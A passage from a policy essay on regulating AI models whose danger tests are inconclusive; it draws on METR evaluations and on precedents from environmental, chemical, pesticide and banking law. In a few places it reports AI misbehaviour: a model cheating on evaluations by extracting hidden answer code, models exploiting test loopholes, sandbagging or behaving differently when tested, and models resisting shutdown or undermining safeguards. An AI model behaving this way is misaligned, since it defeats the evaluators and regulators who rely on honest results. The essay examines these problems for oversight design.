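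Near the ceiling, results also depend more on how analysts process the data. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on earlier ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the uncertainty in the human completion times and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This analysis is a pseudonymous forum post for which AI wrote practically all the code, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed study, but the author has published the code.

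The clearest case of a test failing is METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

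| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years of work. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work but also gives the figure most favourable to a developer that wants to show limited ability. A regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous level of ability should check whether the conclusion holds under every reasonable scoring method, and here it does not.

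METR still assessed the danger, using other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet the level of self-improvement ability that OpenAI's own rules call critical. So the failure of one test does not automatically trigger the default, because other evidence may be good enough. Here the other evidence had weaknesses too. OpenAI supplied some of it, and a trend predicts what a typical new model can do, so it can miss the unusual model that a safety test is supposed to catch.

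A ceiling can also be temporary. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Tasks that require judgement evidently still leave room to measure improvement.

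Longer tasks are harder to calibrate because someone has to find out how long they take a human. Timing five experts on a 100-hour task would take 500 hours of skilled work. Evaluators may have to estimate the times instead, which lets them test more capable systems but makes the time scale less certain.

### When a test measures something else

A test with plenty of hard tasks can still mislead if its scores do not reflect the danger. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that uses automated checks to grade models' solutions to 500 programming problems, had this kind of fault. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which The Decoder covers in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found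 that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

These faults distort the score in opposite directions. A model that has seen the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. But a model that solved everything correctly could lose marks on all 82 flawed problems and score only about 84 percent. An evaluator might take the missing 16 percent as evidence that the model cannot do the hardest work. This mistake is serious when the test is meant to rule out a danger, because the safety case depends on the model's failures being real. Under the rule of three, a broken task that no model can pass would count as a clean trial every time.

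Automated scoring can also make models look more capable than they are. METR found that AI agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. An automated check may accept a program that runs correctly but would be sent back by a colleague. A regulator who treated such scores as proof of danger would overestimate the risk, while one who trusted the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified would underestimate it.

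The time-horizon scale can be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold at 20 minutes would be a poor choice because a small gain in ability or a small measurement error could move a model across it. Fithian recommends reading the horizons alongside plots that show how well the scale works.

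### When the results arrive too late

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a controlled trial much like the one the first section suggested as evidence of safety. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material.

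In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the group with the internet alone. The trial is better evidence than a written exam because it measured what people could do with their hands. It gives no sign that the models of mid-2025 made novices much more likely to complete the whole sequence.

However, the study cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter. With so few successes, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7, and a gain of 7 points would double the success rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times the study's actual size. The full sequence of steps was also so difficult that a model could have helped people considerably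 with the early ones without changing how many finished.

The trial's age is a separate problem. About eight months passed between mid-2025 and publication. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, horizons would have grown about fourfold by publication and about sixteenfold by November 2026. Skill at software does not translate directly into skill at coaching a novice, so this is only a rough guide to how outdated the trial has become, but it is enough to show that a regulator cannot apply the results to a new model without further evidence.

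If an older model helped novices, a newer and more capable one probably can too. But if the older model did not help, that is much weaker evidence about what its successor can do. Developers would use this second kind of result to show safety, and it is the kind that becomes outdated as models improve.

Quicker tests can still fall behind new releases. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon and does not cover every release. In early September its website listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. Delays will also matter more if development speeds up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a METR investigation which found that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. If progress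 doubles in speed, an eight-month trial will be as outdated on completion as a sixteen-month trial would have been before.

Even a recent test can be unreliable if the model behaves differently under test than in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models also increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. More trials do not solve this problem, because the model may behave the same way in all of them.

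### A checklist for declaring failure

A regulator can look for these faults by asking four questions about each test, preferably before the results are in:

1. Do the evaluators know the test's detection power? They should have tried it on cases where they already knew the answer, and the power should be high enough for a pass to change the decision.
2. Does the test have headroom? It should include tasks that the model really cannot do, and the threshold should lie within the range that the tasks measure well.
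3. Are the observations independent? The trials should not be repeats of a few tasks, and separate tests should not be likely to miss a dangerous model for the same reason.
4. Is the test recent enough? Evaluators should have run it on the model in question or on one at least as capable.

Whether a set of imperfect tests is sufficient can depend on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two tests each flag 75 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones, and the chance that a model is dangerous is again 10 percent before testing. If the tests' errors are independent, about 6 percent of dangerous models pass both, and a model that passes both has about a 0.8 percent chance of being dangerous. If both tests miss the same dangerous models, the second adds nothing and the chance stays near 3 percent. With the figures used earlier, the developer could release the model only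 in the first case.

A fault on the checklist does not yet justify the default, because it may be easy to repair. Evaluators can run more trials, replace broken tasks or repeat an old test on the new model. The regulator should ask how long the repair would take and whether anyone knows how to do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems that persist because experts lack a scientific or technical consensus from those that persist because organisations have not put an agreed practice into effect. If a developer has not run an available test, the regulator should order it to do so. The regulator should declare that the tests can no longer settle the question only if no adequate test exists or one could not be ready in time.

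Suppose a developer wants to release a new model at the end of 2026 and offers the trial by Hong and colleagues as evidence that the model will not help novices make biological weapons. The trial is too old and too small. Repeating it with four times as many people would take months, and by then the developer would probably have a newer model. Unless other evidence makes up for these weaknesses, the regulator can declare that the tests have failed to settle the question. The model is then in what Anthropic calls a zone of ambiguity, where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high.

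Suppose a developer wants to release a small model that does badly on a recent written test of laboratory knowledge. Evaluators have checked that capable models and trained biologists reliably pass this test, and the small model gets even the basic questions wrong. The test meets all the conditions, so the regulator should accept the result and not apply the default, even though a user might draw out knowledge that the evaluators did not find.

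### Who should certify the failure

A developer can gain from declaring a test either sound or broken. Under a precautionary default, it benefits from treating a weak test as sound, because a pass lifts the restrictions on the model. If the default is permissive, it benefits from dismissing a test that has found a danger. A developer that already has the required safeguards may even prefer to declare that no test works, because it can then skip expensive testing and avoid embarrassing results.

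Developers often know the most about a test's faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was useful even though OpenAI competes on such benchmarks. It reported specific faults, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separately rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Developers should therefore be able to report a broken test and submit evidence, but someone else should decide whether the test is broken.

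Outside evaluators currently lack the independence for this role. Mother Jones notes in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that their access depends on company policy, and contrasts this with the strict independence required of bank examiners. METR acknowledges the same limitation in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve before publication. METR says it understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

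METR's investigation of Anthropic had a similar weakness. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim. METR's best estimate, a doubled pace, is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends to both sides of it. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the company's own AI, so the share that counts towards the threshold is also uncertain.

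Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version. According to Mother Jones, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the removed evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. Even if that justifies not publishing the evidence, it is a poor reason to withhold it from whoever decides whether the threshold has been crossed, because an official certifier could examine it in confidence.

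The certifier should be a public body, or an auditor that the regulator appoints and pays, with a legal right to the raw results. It should not sell AI models or depend on the developer for access. It should also be separate from whoever designed the test, since test designers have a reason to defend their work. Such a body would still be biased towards holding models back, because people would blame it for approving a model that caused a disaster, but few would notice if it held back a harmless one. To limit this bias, the regulator could require the certifier to state which checklist item the test failed and what a test would have to achieve to pass.

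Governments have begun to discuss parts of this arrangement. Business Standard reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop an international framework within a year, including common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. The countries would still have to agree on the standards and how to apply them.

A certificate that the tests have failed should also have an expiry date. A regulator that certified in May 2026 that METR's tests could not measure time horizons above 16 hours would have been right at that point. By late November METR had longer tasks, and the regulator would have had to examine whether the new test was good enough to replace the old one.

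## Deciding which worst case is plausible

When tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, a regulator has to decide which danger to assume. It cannot simply assume the worst, because almost any system could lead to catastrophe in some imaginable scenario. A translation app could garble a message between two nuclear powers during a crisis, and a homework tutor could teach chemistry to a future poisoner. If the regulator counted such scenarios, it would have to restrict the tutor as severely as a model that can break into computer networks. The rule would no longer distinguish between systems, and developers would have no way to earn lighter treatment.

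The *worst plausible case* is the most harmful outcome for which someone can state a mechanism and offer some evidence. The hard part is deciding how much evidence is enough. American officials faced this question after they wrote a worst-case rule for environmental reviews.

### The American worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these statements, issued a rule about missing information. When the council replaced the rule eight years later, it reprinted the original text (Council on Environmental Quality, 1986).

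An agency that lacked information about a significant harm first had to say so. If the information was essential to the choice and the cost was not exorbitant, the agency had to obtain it. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it went ahead, it had to publish a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) found no record of why it had required this analysis, but thought the purpose was apparently to stop agencies from ignoring unknown harms.

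In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the rule to an oil port. The Army Corps of Engineers had approved the port in Galveston Bay, a Texas estuary that serves as a nursery for fish and migratory birds. Tankers already using the bay averaged 50,000 deadweight tons, and the port would admit supertankers of up to 320,000. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the Corps to study what would happen if a supertanker lost its whole cargo. The Corps had modelled only an average spill over 24 hours, and everyone agreed that existing methods could not predict the effects of a total loss beyond the first day.

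The trial judge thought that such an analysis would be guesswork about a remote event. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, holding that the Corps could not leave the event out just because it was remote, since it could state how unlikely the event was and weigh that in its decision. The analysis could also go beyond established methods as long as it started from real information, which here included the bay's known tides and currents. The Corps could still issue the permits once it had published the analysis.

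This case was easy because everyone accepted that a total loss could happen, and a ship cannot spill more than its cargo. Some banking rules rely on a similar limit when they treat a bank as able to lose all of an investment it knows too little about. The harm from an AI model has no such maximum, so a regulator has to find the limit some other way.

A 1984 case, *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark*, was harder because the mechanism was in dispute. Another appeals court ordered the Bureau of Land Management to prepare a worst-case analysis on the assumption that herbicides sprayed in federal forests cause cancer. The Bureau argued that no credible data showed a cancer risk at any dose. The Council on Environmental Quality cited this order when it proposed to drop the rule in 1985. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, had told the Council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis."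 The Council mainly objected that the inquiry had no limit, since anyone could make a worst case worse by adding another variable.

The Council on Environmental Quality may have overstated how far the courts had gone. Some critics replied that no court had demanded a worst-case analysis without any scientific support. The Council did not try to refute them and answered that the method was flawed anyway. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983) had defended the rule as one for "rare but important circumstances". Yost had been the Council's general counsel when it wrote the rule, so he was hardly neutral, but the conditions for applying it were indeed narrow. The rule's weakness was that once it applied, its text set no limit on the scenarios agencies had to imagine.

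### From the worst case to credible evidence

The Council proposed a minimum probability in draft guidance in 1983 but withdrew the draft after critics objected that agencies would stop analysing unlikely catastrophes. Its 1986 rule instead set a standard of evidence. An agency that could not obtain important information had to disclose the gap, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible harm by methods generally accepted among scientists. The agency still had to evaluate unlikely catastrophes if the analysis was supported by credible evidence and was not "pure conjecture".

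Weiss, in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, describes the new rule as a probability threshold, but the rule's text does not fit that description well. It would cover a one-in-a-million accident with a well-understood cause but not an unsupported claim of a 10 percent chance of disaster.

The Council on Environmental Quality also required agencies to include responsible opposing views, so that they could not present only the theory that suited a project. This would matter for AI, where experts disagree about several of the most serious dangers. The requirement to use generally accepted methods is harder to apply to AI, because the field has few. A regulator that insisted on it could exclude a danger merely because research on it is new. The regulator would do better to accept any method that other researchers can inspect and repeat.

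In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens* (1989), the Supreme Court considered whether agencies still had to analyze the worst case after the Council on Environmental Quality had withdrawn its rule requiring them to. The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State without knowing how badly it would affect a herd of mule deer. An appeals court had demanded a worst-case analysis, reasoning that the withdrawn rule had only written down what judges already required. The Supreme Court rejected this account of the rule. It held that the National Environmental Policy Act allowed the Council to require worst-case analysis but did not itself require it, and that the Council had good reasons for the change.

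The Supreme Court added that the Act governs how agencies decide, not what they decide, so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer. The American rule was therefore never a precautionary default, because an agency had to describe the worst case but did not have to act as if it were true. A regulator that holds back AI models because of an assumed danger imposes a much larger burden than a longer impact statement does, so it has more reason to ask for evidence first.

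The 1986 standard is no longer in force either. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) withdrew all of the Council's rules under the Act from 11 April 2025, and a Council rule of January 2026 made the withdrawal final. The Council acted because of a presidential order and doubts about its authority to bind other agencies, not because of a defect in the evidence standard. The Act remains in force, and since 2023 its text has covered "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Earlier court decisions also remain, including a 1973 ruling that agencies may not refuse to forecast effects, though they need not predict unforeseeable ones.

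### An antibiotic in animal feed

A European court adopted a similar standard in a case about a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed in small amounts to make livestock grow faster. The European Union's member governments withdrew permission for this use in December 1998 because they feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Related antibiotics could then stop working against infections that other drugs no longer cured.

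Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, challenged the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99). Its argument was reasonable, because the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health, and nobody had conclusively shown that using the drug on farms made human infections harder to treat.

The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that authorities need not wait until science has fully demonstrated that a risk is real and how serious it is, because by then the harm may have happened. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, and authorities may not insist on zero risk, which does not exist. They may depart from their scientific advisers' opinion only if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

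The virginiamycin case resembles the concern about AI and biological weapons. Both involve a causal chain in which several links have evidence but one important link is unproven. Models can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, and some people have tried to make biological weapons, but it is uncertain whether the answers would get a novice through the practical steps. A regulator could treat that chain as plausible under the Pfizer standard. The story about the translation app has no comparable support, because nobody has shown that governments would rely on such an app in a nuclear crisis or act on its output without checking.

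### Which harms OpenAI tracks

AI developers face the same problem when they decide which dangers to test for. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria. OpenAI tracks an ability closely, with capability thresholds and matching safeguards, if the risk it creates is:

- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
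- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- *Net new*: people could not already bring about the outcome at that scale or cost, or with such limited skills, using the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once it was under way.

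Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The translation app would fail the "net new" criterion, since people could already mistranslate messages in 2021.

The second criterion conflicts with the purpose of a precautionary default, which is to deal with dangers that tests cannot measure. OpenAI places serious harms that miss one or more criteria in "Research Categories" for further study. These include models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that undermine their own safeguards, and help with nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the nuclear danger outside a classified setting. That is a good reason for a company not to have a test, but it does not affect how much damage a nuclear weapon would do.

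OpenAI's Research Categories do have some consequences. If a model reaches a threshold in a tracked area, such as the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires a report on safeguards against the model causing harm on its own initiative. But the research areas have no thresholds of their own at which the company must withhold a model. A developer therefore has fewer duties for a harm it cannot measure than for an equally serious one it can. It also has less reason to develop a test, since a working one could bring new restrictions.

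Unmeasured harms can reasonably be handled differently, but that does not justify leaving them outside the default. Without a measurement, a developer cannot tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and a restriction with no test attached may never end. Requiring measurability also keeps a safety team from spreading its effort over dozens of vague worries. A regulator could use the other four criteria to decide which harms belong on the list, then set thresholds for the measurable ones and provisional restrictions for the rest, with a deadline for developing a test for each.

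Dropping "measurable" would put more weight on "plausible", which OpenAI defines loosely. A causal pathway is easy to invent, and there is one from the poisoner's chemistry tutor to the poisoning. The regulator should therefore also require some scientific support for the pathway, as the court did in *Pfizer*.

### Working out how bad the case could be

Evidence for a mechanism establishes what kind of harm to assume, but not how capable the model is of causing it. A regulator can estimate this capability in five steps. Suppose a developer wants to sell Heron, a hypothetical model that can operate a computer by itself. Heron has solved nearly every task in the developer's hacking test, so the test no longer shows how capable it is.

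The regulator begins by describing how Heron could be used to cause harm. An attacker could have it find a weakness in a hospital's network, break in, and encrypt the patient records and backups for ransom. Criminals have carried out attacks like this without Heron, and in this example security experts estimate that such an attack would take a skilled person about 40 hours. The regulator leaves out a national blackout because nobody has explained how Heron would get from hospital records to the equipment that controls the power grid.

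It then looks for the upper end of the test interval, since the developer bears the burden of proof. OpenAI reasons similarly when it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. If a model may be sandbagging (performing worse in tests than in real use), OpenAI's options include assuming a conservative upper bound. But an interval can be too wide to be useful. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11,400 hours, and Heron's interval is equally uninformative.

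The regulator therefore uses the nearest model with a usable measurement, Heron's predecessor, which is eight months older. It completed half of the hacking tasks that take a person 4 hours, and the 95 percent interval for that task length is 2 to 8 hours. The regulator starts from the upper figure, 8 hours. If the task length doubles every four months, Heron is two doublings ahead, at 32 hours. This assumes that Heron follows the trend, so the regulator should ask whether the developer used a new training method or far more computing power.

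Heron will also become more useful after release, as customers write better instructions and connect it to better tools. If such changes raised the predecessor's result by half during its first six months on sale, the regulator can multiply 32 by 1.5 to get 48 hours. The attack requires 40 hours, so the regulator assumes that Heron could carry it out. A result slightly below 40 would not have ruled out the attack, because the figure is the length of task at which Heron succeeds half the time, and an attacker can try more than once.

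Finally, the regulator asks what the deployment setting allows, because the same model can have a different worst case for each form of release. If Heron can only chat, the worst plausible case is a criminal who works faster with its advice. If customers can give it internet access, Heron could attack several hospitals at once until the developer noticed and cut it off. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can cut it off, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore suggests that evaluators retrain a model for testing if the company plans to release its weights.

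A regulator following these steps can still exaggerate the danger by choosing a pessimistic figure at every step, which is the mistake the European Commission warned about. The 48-hour estimate is pessimistic only about the predecessor's test result. With the best estimate of that result, 4 hours, the answer would be 4 × 4 × 1.5 = 24 hours. Combining the high test result with a doubling every three months and a later gain of 100 percent would give about 102 hours, more than four times as long as the 24-hour estimate.

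If the three errors are independent, they are unlikely all to be large and in the same direction. The pessimistic figures exceed the best estimates by factors of 2, 1.59 and 1.33. Provided each is about equally unlikely, the regulator can combine them on a logarithmic scale:

exp √[(ln 2)² + (ln 1.59)² + (ln 1.33)²] ≈ 2.4.

Multiplying 24 hours by 2.4 gives Heron about 58 hours, still more than the 40 needed for the hospital attack. But for an 80-hour attack, the regulator would presume danger if it stacked the pessimistic figures but not if it combined them. It should publish the best estimate alongside the cautious one, so that the developer can see which assumption produced the result and try to improve on it.

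### Very small probabilities of enormous harm

In the earlier example, a possible loss of $10 quadrillion was enough to block a release even at odds of one in a million. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations could choose a figure a million times larger, and then a one-in-a-trillion chance would be enough to block it.

Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a huge reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. A regulator that multiplies made-up probabilities by unlimited losses has the same weakness.

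The evidence standard excludes most scenarios that combine a tiny probability with enormous harm before anyone calculates an expected loss. When no evidence supports a scenario, a one-in-a-trillion estimate of its probability is not based on data. A developer could just as easily claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that its model will prevent human extinction. Without evidence for either claim, the regulator has no reason to base its decision on one of them.

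Some harms are very unlikely even though their mechanism is well supported. A regulator might want to ignore such harms when their probability falls below a numerical cut-off. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because such a man does not worry about it. This threshold is reasonable for everyday fears but works badly for repeated decisions with very large stakes. If each of 1,000 releases carried an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 percent. A developer could also divide one danger into ten pathways and report that each fell below the cut-off.

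A better cut-off would start from the total acceptable risk. Suppose a government decides that it can accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from all AI releases over ten years, and expects 500 releases. Each release can then carry a risk of about 1 in 500,000 across all its pathways. Elected officials should set the total openly, because it is a political choice, and they would have to lower the limit per release if the number of releases grew.

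A probability cut-off should be no finer than the analysis behind it can support. Suppose a developer calculates that its model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but 1 in 10,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake. If the true chance of catastrophe in those cases is 1 percent, the possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. The regulator should add that amount to the calculated risk before comparing it with the limit.

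Developers of unverifiable systems will seldom be able to show that the probability of a harm is below a cut-off of 1 in 500,000. By the rule of three, testing alone would take about 1.5 million independent trials without a failure. A developer might instead combine measurements of separate safeguards. If a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 1 time in 200, the probability is 1 in 8 million if the failures are independent, although a single attack might defeat all three. When nobody can estimate the probability, the regulator cannot apply the cut-off and should keep the harm on its list as long as the evidence supports the mechanism.

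## Writing the presumption into a rule

Once a regulator has decided which harm to assume, it needs a rule for what happens to the developer while the evidence is missing. Lawmakers and supervisors have written such rules for chemicals, pesticides and bank investments, and the European Union has written one for AI. Each rule needs a trigger (the fact that brings the presumption into force), a consequence, and a way to rebut the presumption.

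The rules differ most in what happens when the presumption applies. European chemicals law keeps the product off the market, while American pesticide law tightens a safety limit. Banking rules require the bank to fund more of an investment with shareholders' money. The EU's AI law puts the model in a category with extra duties.

### Keeping the product off the market

Until 2007, tens of thousands of chemicals sold in Europe since before 1981 could stay on the market with little testing. Public authorities had to find out which ones were dangerous, and they assessed only a small fraction. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, moved this work to industry. Under Article 5, headed "No data, no market", a company may not make or sell a chemical in the EU until it has registered the chemical and submitted safety data, with some exceptions.

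The amount of data required depends on how much of the chemical the company makes or imports each year. Requirements start at 1 tonne, with basic properties and short tests, and increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. From 10 tonnes the company also has to assess how people can use the chemical safely, and from 100 tonnes the requirements include longer animal studies. Tonnage is an easily measured but rough proxy for exposure. It has little to do with toxicity, so a very toxic chemical sold in small quantities can need less data than a mild one sold in bulk.

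The rule is less strict than its heading suggests. For the longer animal studies, a company first submits a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency. This avoids needless animal testing, but it also means the company can sell the chemical before anyone has done the study.

The regulation limits the agency's first check of each new file to whether it contains every required item. The agency examines the quality of the data later, in a sample of files. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum sample from 5 percent of the files in each tonnage band to 20 percent. The agency has often found important safety information missing from the files it examined in depth, but it concentrates on files that look weak, so gaps are probably less common across all files. Companies could usually keep selling a chemical while they filled the gaps.

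An AI regulator that required a safety case before release would need enough staff to read the safety cases, or fines large enough to deter developers from filing worthless ones when some go unread. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by filing a worthless safety case and releasing its model early. To make this unprofitable on average, the fine has to exceed $250 million if the regulator examines one case in five, or $1 billion if it examines one in twenty.

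### Adding a fixed safety margin

In 1993 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that limits on pesticides in food might not protect young children, who eat more for their weight than adults do and whose bodies are still developing. Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to apply an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children when it sets a limit for a pesticide residue. The extra margin allows for children's possible sensitivity and for gaps in the data. The agency may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for infants and children.

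The margin comes on top of toxicologists' usual factor of 100, so it would lower a limit of 0.5 milligrams a day to 0.05. Suppose children already take in 0.03 milligrams a day of a pesticide, and its maker wants farmers to use it on apples too, which would add 0.04. The total of 0.07 is well within the usual limit but above the stricter one. The maker can keep its existing sales and either pay for a study of young animals, in the hope of removing the margin, or give up the use on apples.

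The margin of 10, like the margin of 100, is a convention. But because Congress chose it in advance, the EPA does not have to guess the result of a study that has not been done. It needs judgement only when a maker asks for a smaller margin, because it must then decide which data are reliable. The EPA has often lowered the margin to 3 or removed it.

A regulator could apply a margin of this kind to an AI capability threshold. Suppose the danger begins when a model can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. With a tenfold margin, stronger safeguards would apply from 4 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the safeguards would apply about 13 months earlier than they would without the margin. A developer with good evidence about its model might be allowed a threefold margin instead, so the safeguards would apply only about six months earlier.

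The margin would also move the decision to a point that evaluators can measure. In the spring of 2026 METR's tests could not reliably tell a 40-hour model from a 20-hour one, but they worked well at 4 hours. But the leading models had all passed 4 hours by then, so a regulator using this margin would have treated them all as dangerous, and their developers could have rebutted that presumption only with evidence from some other test.

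### Charging for the largest possible loss

Banks fund themselves partly with borrowed money and partly with capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on international standards, lets some banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital their trading requires. These models rely on market prices, so for each risk factor, such as a share price or an interest rate, the bank counts the real prices it can document. The bank needs at least 100 such prices in the past year, or at least 24 with no 90-day period containing fewer than four.

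Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the treatment of a risk factor depends on how many prices the bank has for it. With enough prices, the bank calculates its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, for a period of market stress. With too few, it must design a stress scenario for that risk factor that is at least as cautious as that calculation. If the supervisor will not accept any scenario from the bank, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss.

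The EU has adopted this rule. Better Regulation's *Article 325bk Calculation of stress scenario risk measure* (2019) reproduces the law, which requires banks to develop their scenarios "to the satisfaction of their competent authorities". The supervisor does not have to prove that a scenario is too mild. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023) sets out the calculation, and the method depends on how much data the bank has. The bank first collects the risk factor's price changes over ten business days during a stressed period. With 200 or more, it can use the historical record directly. With 12 to 199, it uses a formula for smaller samples, and with fewer than 12, it uses a fallback method based on other risk factors or standard values. The bank must also add an allowance for statistical uncertainty.

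Suppose a bank owns $100 million of shares in a small company, and the shares rarely trade. It has 40 price changes from the stressed period, and the small-sample formula gives two severe shocks, a fall of 35 percent and a rise of 50 percent. The bank then calculates its loss under four shocks, namely these two and four-fifths of each. The smaller shocks matter mainly for options, which can lose more in a modest price movement than in a large one. Since this bank simply owns the shares, a rise does it no harm:

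| Shock to the share price | Bank's result |
|---|---|
| Fall of 35 percent | Loss of $35 million |
| Fall of 28 percent | Loss of $28 million |
| Rise of 40 percent | Gain of $40 million |
| Rise of 50 percent | Gain of $50 million |

The largest loss is $35 million, so the bank needs that much capital for the shares, before later adjustments for its other holdings and for the time it would need to sell. If the supervisor rejects the scenario, the bank must assume that the shares become worthless and needs $100 million.

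The missing evidence therefore ties up another $65 million of shareholders' money. If that money costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the extra cost is $5.2 million a year. The rule works as a penalty default, but the bank can choose how to respond. It has a reason to spend up to $5.2 million a year on better data, and if the data would cost more, it can keep paying or sell the shares.

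Some investments have no maximum loss. If the bank had borrowed the shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less, its loss would grow as the price rose, and a share price has no ceiling. In that case the bank asks experts for a figure that, with 99.95 percent certainty, its loss will not exceed. This leaves a 1 in 2,000 chance of a larger loss.

The loss from an AI model often has no upper limit, and without a record of similar losses, experts would struggle to estimate its maximum size. Capital that a developer sets aside also protects people only if there is enough to pay for the damage, and it cannot reverse deaths. A developer could perhaps set aside enough for a wave of attacks on hospital networks, but no company could set aside $10 trillion for a pandemic.

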